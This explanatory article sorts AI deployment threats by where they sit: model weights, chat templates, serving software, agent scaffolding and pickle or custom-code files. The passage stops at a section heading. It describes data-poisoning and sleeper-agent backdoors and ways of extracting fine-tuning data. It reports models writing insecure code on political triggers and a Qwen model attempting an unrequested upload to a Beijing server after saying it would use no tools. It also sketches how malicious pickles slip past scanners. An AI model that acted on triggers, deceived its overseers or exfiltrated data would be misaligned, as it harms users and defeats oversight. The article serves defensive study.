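# Which AI deployment threats come from model weights and which from agent scaffolding

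## What is running when a model is deployed

A large language model is a computer system that predicts how a text continues. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. A chatbot also needs software that loads the weights, feeds text through them and returns the result. An agent, a system that edits files or sends email on a user's behalf, needs more software still. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools for taking actions.

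Whether a deployed "model" can steal data or run code depends on which part of the deployment is meant. The weights can contain a backdoor, meaning behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The same download can contain a hostile script. An instruction hidden in an email can lead to the theft of a file even when neither is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates six mechanisms, mostly by where they sit: the weights, persistent memory, the agent's plugins and configuration, hostile text that arrives at run time, executable malware in a package, and data collection or careless storage by a hosted service. All six can lead to the same loss of data, but an investigator would look for different evidence of each, and each calls for a different fix.

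### One request, from prompt to action

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's computer and calls a model over the network. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent handles a request, such as one for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

The scaffolding (many engineers call it the harness) first builds a prompt that ends with the user's message. Before that message, it puts instructions written for the particular model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask permission, any standing instructions from the user's configuration files, and the current folder. Codex sends all this to OpenAI's server as structured data. The server puts the opening items in order and adds its own system message before the model runs.

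Next, a chat template turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens. This happens out of sight with a hosted model, but a downloaded model comes with the template alongside its weights. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly released models, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and the template adds the markers that show who is speaking. Two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B use different markers, and either one performs far worse with the wrong set. If the template omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Anyone who can edit the template can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

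The serving software then runs the computation. *The Life of a Request Inside vLLM*, an engineer's account of a popular open-source serving program, distinguishes the model's role from the program's. The model uses the input and weights to compute a score for every possible next token. The serving program accepts requests, converts text to tokens, decides which requests to process together, manages memory, picks a token according to the scores and streams the result back. It repeats the cycle for each new token.

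The model returns text, either a reply for the user or a tool call, which in the README example is a request to read the file. Hugging Face's *Tool use* says that "A model cannot actually call the tool itself." The developer's code has to carry out the call and add the result to the conversation. In the guide's weather example, the model receives the name, description and arguments of a temperature function, but not its code, and emits a request for the temperature in Paris in Celsius. The function is a stub that returns 22 for any city. The developer's code passes back 22, and the model reports that it is 22°C in Paris.

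A program also has to detect tool calls in the model's output. vLLM's *Tool Calling* describes an automatic mode in which the model generates freely and a parser searches the raw text for calls, whose arguments may be malformed. Other modes constrain generation so that the arguments fit the expected format, but neither kind of mode checks whether the call should be made.

Codex now reads the README, appends the contents to the earlier prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run many times within one turn, and it stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin points out that the main output is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine, rather than this final message.

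### Five parts and who supplies them

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A sequence of tokens | A score for each possible next token | The model's developer, or someone who has fine-tuned, merged or compressed a released model |
| Model package (configuration, tokenizer, chat template, sometimes code) | Messages and tool definitions | Tokens in the format the model expects, and settings for the serving software | Whoever published the download |
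| Serving software | Requests, plus the weights and the package | Text | An open-source project for local use, the model company for hosted use |
| Scaffolding | The user's request, files, memory, tool results | Prompts, actions on the machine, a reply to the user | A model company, an open-source project or the organisation deploying the agent |
| Network | Data from any program with permission to send | Data on someone else's machine, and whatever comes back | The organisation deploying the agent, or its cloud provider |

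Scaffolding varies widely between deployments. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent harnesses, most of them for coding, four from model companies and seven from open-source projects. Every harness involves the same seven design decisions: the loop, communication with the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and extensions. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of code. It has one tool, which runs shell commands, and its safety measures are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and operating-system sandboxes on three platforms. The same weights could run under either harness, so the same output could delete a folder in one deployment and be stopped by a permission check in the other.

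Most of a commercial agent's own code is scaffolding, or harness. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an independent analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysis classed about 1.6% of the codebase as AI decision logic and the remaining 98.4% as harness, including safety controls, tool orchestration and context management.

A deployed agent can also combine parts from different suppliers. Users can connect Codex to any server that implements the same interface, and Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source harness, can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable back ends. Users can also add tools from other parties through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to external services. Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools added through MCP run outside it and must enforce their own limits.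 A company that says it has "sandboxed the agent" may therefore have sandboxed only one of several tools.

### What the weights can and cannot do

The weights, together with the architecture that the package's configuration specifies, define a function. Write $x$ for the tokens of the prompt, $y$ for the tokens of the output and $\theta$ for the weights. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

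$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The serving software computes each factor with one pass of arithmetic through the weights. That arithmetic doesn't open files or network connections. If the output is a command to erase a disk, it is only text at this point, and it has an effect only if a person acts on it or a program executes it. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that when models run without tools, many failures end at the generated output unless a person or another component does something with it. Matsuoka concludes that a model running locally with no network access has no means of its own to "phone home", even if its weights encode malicious intent.

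If the scaffolding executes whatever the model emits, the weights are in charge for practical purposes. Matsuoka's notation shows why this is not true of every deployment. It describes the behaviour of a whole agent as $p_\theta(a \mid x, e, m, h)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $a$ an output or action, $x$ the current conversation, $e$ the state of the environment (retrieved documents, for instance), $m$ the persistent memory and $h$ the state and policy of the harness. The weights receive $e$ and $m$ only as tokens that the scaffolding has put into the prompt, and $h$ determines which outputs become actions. Hostile weights can therefore steer anything the scaffolding permits, but nothing else. A clean model that is somewhat prone to following bad instructions can do more damage in a harness with excessive privileges than a malicious model with no authority to act.

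### The sorting question

This suggests testing any threat by asking which parts must be present for the harm to occur and which single part, if removed, would prevent it. Tools and network access can be removed entirely. A deployment cannot run without weights or serving software, so "removing" either means replacing it with a version known to be sound.

A model might tell a user that two medicines are safe together when they are not. This harm requires weights that make the false sentence probable, software that generates it and a reader who believes it. It requires no tools and no egress (a network path by which data can leave), so disconnecting the machine from the network would not prevent the error, but better weights would. In the weather example, the weights worked correctly and a function in the developer's code returned the false number, so replacing the weights would not fix it.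 The test has to trace how a harm arises, since the symptom alone can be misleading.

An attacker can steal a password through an agent only if the agent can reach the password, the model produces text that requests reading and sending it, the scaffolding carries out the request, and the data has a way out to the attacker. The request may come from a backdoor in the weights, or from an uncompromised model that obeys an instruction planted in a web page, which is prompt injection. Replacing the weights stops the backdoor but may do little about prompt injection. Blocking outbound data stops both, but this is harder with a remote model, as in Codex, because every request already sends the conversation off the machine.

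The third case is code that runs when someone loads a model file. The attack requires a package that contains executable code and a program that runs that code during loading. It can work even if the weights are harmless and the model never generates a token. Removing the agent's tools does not stop it, because the code does not use them. Removing the code from the package prevents the attack, as does loading the package with software that does not run the code.

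Sometimes fixing a single part of the system can't prevent a harm, because the harm has several independent routes. Matsuoka analyses a scenario in which a dormant destructive rule ends up in many agents at once. An attacker could place it in a component before release, plant it in the agents' memory afterwards, or have one agent pass it to the next. Scanning the weights or filtering prompts leaves at least one of these routes open. Matsuoka therefore looks for cut sets, which are minimal combinations of controls that block every route. The sorting question applies the same analysis to one route at a time.

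### Inherited, amplified and agent-native threats

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, ask a narrower version of this question, about the model and the scaffolding only. The survey's current version covers 274 papers, 86 of them on threats, and puts attacks into three classes:

- An *inherited* threat works against a standalone model and carries over to the agent with no change in mechanism or effectiveness.
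- An *amplified* threat also has its mechanism in the base model, but the paper reports a higher success rate, fewer refusals or a wider reachable surface once the scaffolding is there.
- An *agent-native* threat has no workable form without some component of the scaffolding: memory, a tool interface, a channel between agents or a planning loop.

If a paper tests both a standalone model and an agent, the surveyors classify the threat by comparing the results. If it tests only the agent, they call the threat amplified when the paper traces the effect to a specific component, and otherwise leave it unclassified. Under these rules, 50.5% of the attacks were agent-native, 41.4% were inherited or amplified, and 8.1% were left unclassified. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training, were mostly model-side threats (20 of 25 were inherited or amplified). Most prompt injections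 (23 of 36) were agent-native, because many arrive through tool results that a standalone model never receives.

In an experiment the survey recounts, Chiang and colleagues (2025) measured amplification step by step. They gave GPT-4o the same malicious instructions while adding parts of an agent around it, leaving the weights unchanged. Alone, the model refused every request. It clearly refused 93.3% of them when the user's goal was moved into the system prompt. That rate fell to 73.3% when the model generated actions over several steps, and then to 53.3% when a running record of events was fed back to it. The components also depended on one another. When the goal stayed in the user's message, every jailbreak failed, even with the other parts in place.

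Shahriar and colleagues admit that reasonable coders could draw the line between amplified and agent-native differently, and they have released the basis for each decision. The percentages deserve some caution because they depend on these judgments and because they count attacks that researchers chose to publish, which is weak evidence of how often those attacks occur in practice.

Threats that the survey classes as "agent-native" are not always located in the scaffolding. Two of them, the backdoor attacks by Yang and colleagues (2024) and Ye and colleagues (2025), poison training data, which puts the behaviour in the weights. They count as agent-native because the harm cannot occur without an agent to carry it out. Under the sorting question, they are combined threats because they need both a behaviour trained into the weights and a power granted by the scaffolding. Code that runs at load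 time fits none of the three classes, since it depends on neither the model's behaviour nor an agent.

### Where a threat enters and where it does harm

In the backdoor cases, as in many other threats, the attacker gets in at one layer and the damage happens at another. Shahriar and colleagues record these in separate columns, one for the channel through which an attack arrives and one for the stage at which the agent's behaviour first goes wrong. For example, an attacker may poison an agent's memory through an ordinary user query. Nothing looks wrong until the agent retrieves the corrupted record, perhaps many turns later, and the harmful action comes after that.

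*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) is a security test for agents built around this separation. It lists five entry points: the user's own messages, untrusted external content, compromised tools or plugins, contaminated memory, and failures that need no attacker because the model misjudges an ambiguous task. It also lists seven kinds of impact, from deleted files and leaked credentials to unauthorised payments, and assigns each of its 496 base tasks one entry point and one impact. An entry point can lead to several impacts, and several entry points can lead to the same one. Contaminated memory is on both lists. It is an impact when a malicious web page causes the agent to store a bad rule, and an entry point when a later session starts with that rule already in memory.

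An attack that steals passwords may enter through the weights or through a web page that the scaffolding fetches, but in either case the passwords leave over the network. Malicious code that runs when the model loads enters with the package and does its harm on whatever machine runs the serving software. A control at the point of harm can stop attacks from several entry points, including ones nobody has thought of, but it leaves the source in place, where it can lead to other attacks. A control at the point of entry removes only one source. In Matsuoka's scenario, deleting the triggering email leaves the rule in the agents' memory, and replacing the model leaves the malicious plugin in place.

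## What weights can do without any tools

Without tools, a model's weights can only make some texts more likely than others. The model can still give a wrong answer, write code with a security hole or refuse a request, and training can make it do any of these only when a trigger appears.

### What counts as a backdoor

The formal definition compares two models. Let $\theta_0$ be the clean weights and $\theta'$ the altered ones. Write $\tau(x)$ for the prompt $x$ with the trigger added, and $A$ for the outputs the attacker wants. The altered weights contain a backdoor if they meet two conditions. On ordinary prompts the two models behave almost identically:

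$$D\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x),\; p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is a distance between two probability distributions over outputs, and $\varepsilon$ is small. On prompts with the trigger, the altered model produces the attacker's output far more often than the clean one:

$$p_{\theta'}(A \mid \tau(x)) \gg p_{\theta_0}(A \mid \tau(x))$$

The attack success rate is the left-hand side averaged over many prompts. The trigger can be an odd string of characters, but $\tau$ could also change the prompt's topic or the date it mentions.

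In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure both conditions and a third. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs in which the model behaves normally when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share when the prompt contains something similar to the trigger. If near-trigger accuracy is high, a tester who guesses the trigger approximately will see nothing unusual.

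An attacker can create such a model by adding examples to its training data, which is known as data poisoning. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the text in its examples. With a set $C$ of clean examples and a set $P$ of poisoned ones, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in C} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{(x,a)\in P} \log p_\theta(a \mid \tau(x))$$

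The first sum keeps behaviour on ordinary prompts unchanged, and the second ties the attacker's output $a$ to the trigger. Souly and colleagues did this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with three kinds of example: harmless instructions followed by normal answers, harmful questions followed by refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger added, followed by harmful answers. Only the trigger separates the harmful questions the model is trained to refuse from those it is trained to answer, so the model can fit both groups only by making its response depend on the trigger.

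Poisoning the model took few examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate barely changed when the researchers raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high, and the poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without the poison. The researchers got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies examples and never handles the weights.

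Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they check only the first condition, which the attacker has trained the model to meet. If the trigger appears by chance in one test prompt in a million, a test set of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of not containing it. The definition also compares the suspect model with a clean one, but someone who downloads a model usually has only $\theta'$.

### From *Sleeper Agents* to 250 documents

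*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made backdoors a central worry in AI safety. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with vulnerabilities when it gave a later one. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove this behaviour. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked bad behaviour and penalised it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to find.

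*Sleeper Agents* assumed that someone had already put a backdoor in the model. The researchers controlled the training, so the attacker in the paper is a developer or an insider. The paper did not establish how easily an outsider could insert a backdoor by publishing documents that a developer later collects from the web.

Earlier work on that question assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the attack would get harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in the largest experiments of their kind at the time.

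They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Three random seeds for every combination brought the total to 72 models.

The researchers implanted a denial-of-service behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers then had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

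With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of over 200, but none of the attacks worked with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035% for the smallest. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training tokens, as was previously assumed, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

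A second set of experiments started instead from a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Packing many of them into the same training step made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

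The number 250 applies to these behaviours and models. The threshold for gibberish is between 100 and 250 documents, and a more complicated behaviour might need more. Souly and colleagues leave that question open and name backdoors in agents as a case for future study. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the 671 billion of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model released that January. The attacker's documents must also get past any filtering the developer applies. This may not be hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

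The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of assistant training, but in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The durable backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were added after pretraining. So there is good evidence that an outsider can plant a backdoor with little effort and that some backdoors last, but none of these studies showed an easily planted one lasting in a large model that had been through full safety training.

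### Deliberate backdoors and side effects of training

A model can respond to a trigger that nobody planted. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports what looks like such a case in DeepSeek-R1, the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers ran the downloadable model directly, to rule out filters in DeepSeek's app or online service. They gave it 50 coding tasks and varied only a phrase in the system prompt about the customer, such as the type of organisation or where it was based. They tested each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, one of them blank, for 30,250 prompts in all. A second language model rated the security of the code and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample of 85 responses.

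With no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, though none of these details was relevant to the task.

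Each version of the phrase had 250 responses, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. With 121 versions, a few gaps that large could arise by chance. The effect is more convincing because it appeared for several subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and because other teams have since found something similar in other models.

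*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test by Hirundo, a company that sells edits to model weights. Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name, and then attacked each running app. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one, with 190 apps in each group. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, a flaw that exposed each user's stored secrets to all other users appeared 28% more often. Telling the model to write secure code did not close the gap. Luria also cites tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which a prompt saying that the code was for the US government made the output of three out of four Chinese coding models less secure.

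Hirundo then edited the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all the gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the edited model produced working apps as often as the original. Luria says this proves the weakness is in the weights. The evidence is strong because the test changed the weights and kept the prompts and settings the same, though it comes from a company with a product to sell. CrowdStrike's earlier tests of the downloaded R1 had also pointed to the weights, leaving the chat template as the only other possible source.

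Researchers can trace a behavior to a model's weights without knowing what caused it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", may have taught the model to associate names such as Falun Gong with bad things in general. The insecure code would then be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave worse on unrelated ones. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to be sure.

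The size and spread of the effect fit that explanation. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia changed nearly every output that followed the trigger, and similar phrases didn't set them off. In R1, most of the code written for a customer in Tibet was still free of serious flaws, and many related subjects also affected the code. But an attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion might also choose a small effect spread over many subjects, so the rates alone cannot rule out intent. Hirundo's edit doesn't rule it out either, because removing political training might also remove a planted behaviour. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data, the developer's records or someone who took part.

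Whether someone planted the behaviour or it is a side effect, a company that uses the code can first review what the model writes, or replace or edit the weights. Its next steps depend on the cause. If someone planted the behaviour, there may be more triggers, and the company has reason to distrust everything else from that supplier, including any scripts in the download. If it is a side effect, the developer may not know about it and might fix it when told. In either case, outsiders who learn of the behaviour can exploit it.

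### Who completes the harm

A wrong answer usually does harm when a reader believes it, but it can also do harm when a program uses the model's output as data. For example, a mail system might ask a model whether each message is spam and deliver the ones it labels "clean". The model has no tools and controls only the label it returns, but a backdoor that makes it answer "clean" whenever a message contains the trigger would let an attacker's mail through. Gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues produced does more damage to a program that stops working without valid output than to a reader, who notices it at once.

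Insecure code from a model causes harm only after a developer accepts it, a server runs it, and an intruder finds the flaw. CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web app for a Uyghur community organisation and got a working one with a sign-up form, stored passwords and an admin panel. It had no login checks, so anyone could open the admin panel and read the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while the same request for a football fan club produced much milder ones. Disconnecting the model from the network would not have protected the app's users, because the flaw was in the code itself. A security review before release could have caught it.

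A model can give readers a slanted account without any tools, and those readers usually have no other account to compare it with. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one of DeepSeek's open models produced the claim that there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed. A model that other developers had derived from it produced the statement that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". On Hirundo's set of politically sensitive questions, 89.8% of the answers from one of Alibaba's Qwen models were censored or followed the party line, and Hirundo says its edits cut this to 2.8%.

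This kind of slant is open because anyone who asks the question can see the answer. A planted slant could be much narrower. Souly and colleagues cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who needed only 100 poisoned examples to make an earlier language model treat a chosen phrase as negative. If the phrase were a company's name, the slant would harm that company through people who read the model's reviews or a program that adds up the model's ratings.

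Selective refusal causes harm when the user gives up, or when a program treats the refusal as final and drops the case. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of attempts, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning often contained a full plan for the task, sometimes with pieces of code, but its final answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter and concluded that the refusal came from the weights. Users can see a refusal and try another model, but they get no such warning when the model gives them a working app with an open admin panel.

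### Fine-tuning data that stays in the weights

Altered weights can also harm a later user who trains them further. Many organisations download an open model and fine-tune it on their own records, such as support conversations or legal files. Any model may memorise some of its training text, but someone who alters the weights before publishing them can make the model retain much more, in a form that is easier to recover.

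Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, show how this works at the level of a single unit in the network. Such a unit computes $h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is its input and $w$ and $b$ are weights. Suppose one training example activates the unit, and let $g$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $h$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w' = w - \eta g\,x, \qquad b' = b - \eta g$$

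The change in $w$ is a scaled copy of the input, and the change in $b$ is the scale. Anyone who knows the weights before and after can divide one by the other:

$$x = \frac{w' - w}{b' - b}$$

In normal training, thousands of later examples overwrite this copy or blend with it. Feng and Tramèr set up units that each respond to one example and then stay inactive, so the copy survives to the end of fine-tuning. Each unit retains the network's internal representation of the text, which an attacker still has to turn back into words.

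This method requires the fine-tuned weights. The attacker published the original weights and so already has them, and gets the fine-tuned ones if the victim releases the fine-tuned model or someone steals it.

Zhexin Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted a model's fine-tuning data using only the ability to query the fine-tuned model. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, they trained a model before release to repeat queries from its training data when it received a particular instruction. The model still did this after fine-tuning, and repeated queries from the new owner's data as well. In realistic settings, they recovered up to 76% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word.

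A fine-tuned model never sends its training data anywhere by itself. An outside attacker has no access to the model if the organisation keeps both the weights and the chat window private, but a public chatbot gives every visitor the access that Zhang and colleagues used. Blocking the server's outbound connections would not stop the leak, because the data leaves in ordinary replies to permitted users.

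### The public record on major models

Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far. In August 2026 Viola Zhou reported in the technology magazine Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, though US officials name backdoors as one reason to restrict such models. According to Shopifreaks' summary, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), the article treats censorship as a separate problem, which developers can train out after release.

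Two kinds of evidence help test the claim. The first is the insecure code that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen reported before the article appeared. Luria calls these findings "early evidence of backdoors", which is defensible if the definition is read as purely behavioural. A phrase in the prompt shifts the model's behaviour, and the edited Qwen3-Coder can substitute for the missing clean model. But the shift is modest, and officials worry about a "security backdoor" that somebody planted in order to use it, which nobody has shown here.

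The second is an incident from October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an agent and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model tried to send a test file to a storage server in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The test environment had no internet connection, so nothing got out. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) adds that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests, and that Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

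If this was a backdoor, nobody has found its trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that when Cohere ran the same prompt again from the start, the model wrote a normal detection rule. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point had the model complete the unfinished upload command 64 times. The completions named 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, which counts against a hidden instruction to send data to one fixed address.

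Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, points out that every replay begins after the model has started the command, so the results give little evidence of how often it would begin an upload that nobody asked for. Wes judges that the evidence supports an unsafe attempted action but does not prove a backdoor. That seems right, and Rest of World's claim still holds in early December 2026. No public report has yet identified a trigger in a major Chinese model, reproduced the hidden behaviour it sets off and shown that somebody put it there.

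How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely anyone would have been to find such a backdoor. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the record, that a given model contains one, and $d$ the probability that someone would have found and published it by now if it did. Given that nobody has, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{none documented}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

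If the probability of a backdoor starts at an illustrative 10%, finding none lowers it to about 1% when searches would catch nine backdoors in ten, but only to about 9% when they would catch one in ten.

For a crude backdoor, $d$ is probably high. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to figures cited by Reuters, so many people would have encountered a behaviour triggered by common words. Outsiders can also run and edit open weights themselves, as CrowdStrike and Hirundo did, which they can't do with a model available only as a hosted service. The clean record is therefore fairly good evidence against backdoors that activate often.

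The lack of documented cases is weak evidence against a backdoor with a precise trigger, such as one organisation's internal project name. To document one, someone would have to hit on the trigger, notice that the output was wrong, rule out the template and the surrounding software as causes, and publish. In a November report issued with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a rare trigger, which supports the warning, but this is true for a model from any country, and a test that could not have found a backdoor is not evidence either way about whether one exists.

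Wes concludes from the Qwen case that replacing a model and tightening its permissions are separate decisions that don't need the same evidence. One blocked attempt is enough reason for a company to stop a detection-writing agent from uploading files anywhere, even while others are still investigating what is in the weights.

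## Code and templates packaged with the weights

An investigator has to separate a model's weights from everything else in the download before examining them. The download may be a folder or one large file, and some of its contents are programs that run on the user's machine.

| Item in the download | What it holds | Does it run as a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in safetensors format | Numbers, with a list of their names and shapes | No |
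| Weights in pickle format | Numbers, with instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, when someone opens the file |
| Configuration and tokenizer settings | Layer sizes, vocabulary, other settings | Normally no |
| Custom model code | Python files that define an unusual architecture | Yes, at loading and again on each request |
| Chat template | A script that formats conversations | Yes, on each chat request |

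### Why opening a pickle can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file and restoring it later. PyTorch, the main library for building models, adopted it, so for years weights were usually shared as pickle files.

A pickle contains a list of instructions that an interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild a saved object. Some instructions put numbers and text on a stack. Others import a function by name or call it with values from the stack. According to the *pickle* page of the Python documentation, the file holds only the function's name, so the function's code must already be on the computer that opens the file.

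A pickle file can have functions called as it loads, which has legitimate uses. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that restores an array of weights by calling its own function to read them from a second file. But the interpreter will call any function it can import, and Python includes functions that run operating-system commands. An attacker can write a pickle that names one of these functions and supplies the command. The command runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file, and it can finish before the model has loaded. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) identifies the instruction that calls functions as the one attackers exploit. The Python documentation tells users never to open a pickle from an untrusted source.

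Researchers have found malicious pickles on Hugging Face that profile the victim's machine, steal credentials or give the attacker a remote command line. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on the site use the pickle format. They also found that in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle, and 21% offered the model in no other format. People downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month.

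Scanners look for the names of functions known to be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one by using functions the scanners didn't list and the other by reaching a listed function indirectly. PyTorch's restricted loader instead permits only a short list of functions, and recent versions of PyTorch use it by default. It is safer, but it rejected at least one model in 219 of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories the researchers examined. The language-processing library flair turns the restriction off so that its own models will load.

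The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and permits only those. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. That is a clear improvement, but a user whose harmless model won't load still has a reason to turn the protection off.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to store weights in a file that cannot execute code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the arrays of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loading program only has to copy numbers into memory. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's site.

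However, many publishers have kept the old pickle file beside the new safetensors file. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Users whose software loads the pickle get no benefit from the safetensors copy.

The safetensors format also does not detect backdoors in the weights, so a model that writes insecure code after a trigger will still do so when someone loads it from safetensors. The format's protection does not extend to the other files in the package, including any custom model code.

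A package may need custom code because weights alone don't specify the computation that uses them. Libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers have built-in code for common architectures. For others, the publisher can include Python files in the repository, which Transformers will run if the user turns on an option to trust remote code. Importing a Python file executes the statements in it, so malicious code in the file runs immediately and can do anything a malicious pickle can. The code that performs the model's computation then runs on every request, so it could copy each prompt.

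A user may have a good reason to turn this option on, such as running a model that won't load otherwise. Choosing safetensors doesn't protect against the code, which is in a different file, though the user may believe it does. Loading the same weights with a trusted implementation of the architecture would remove the threat.

### A program that formats every conversation

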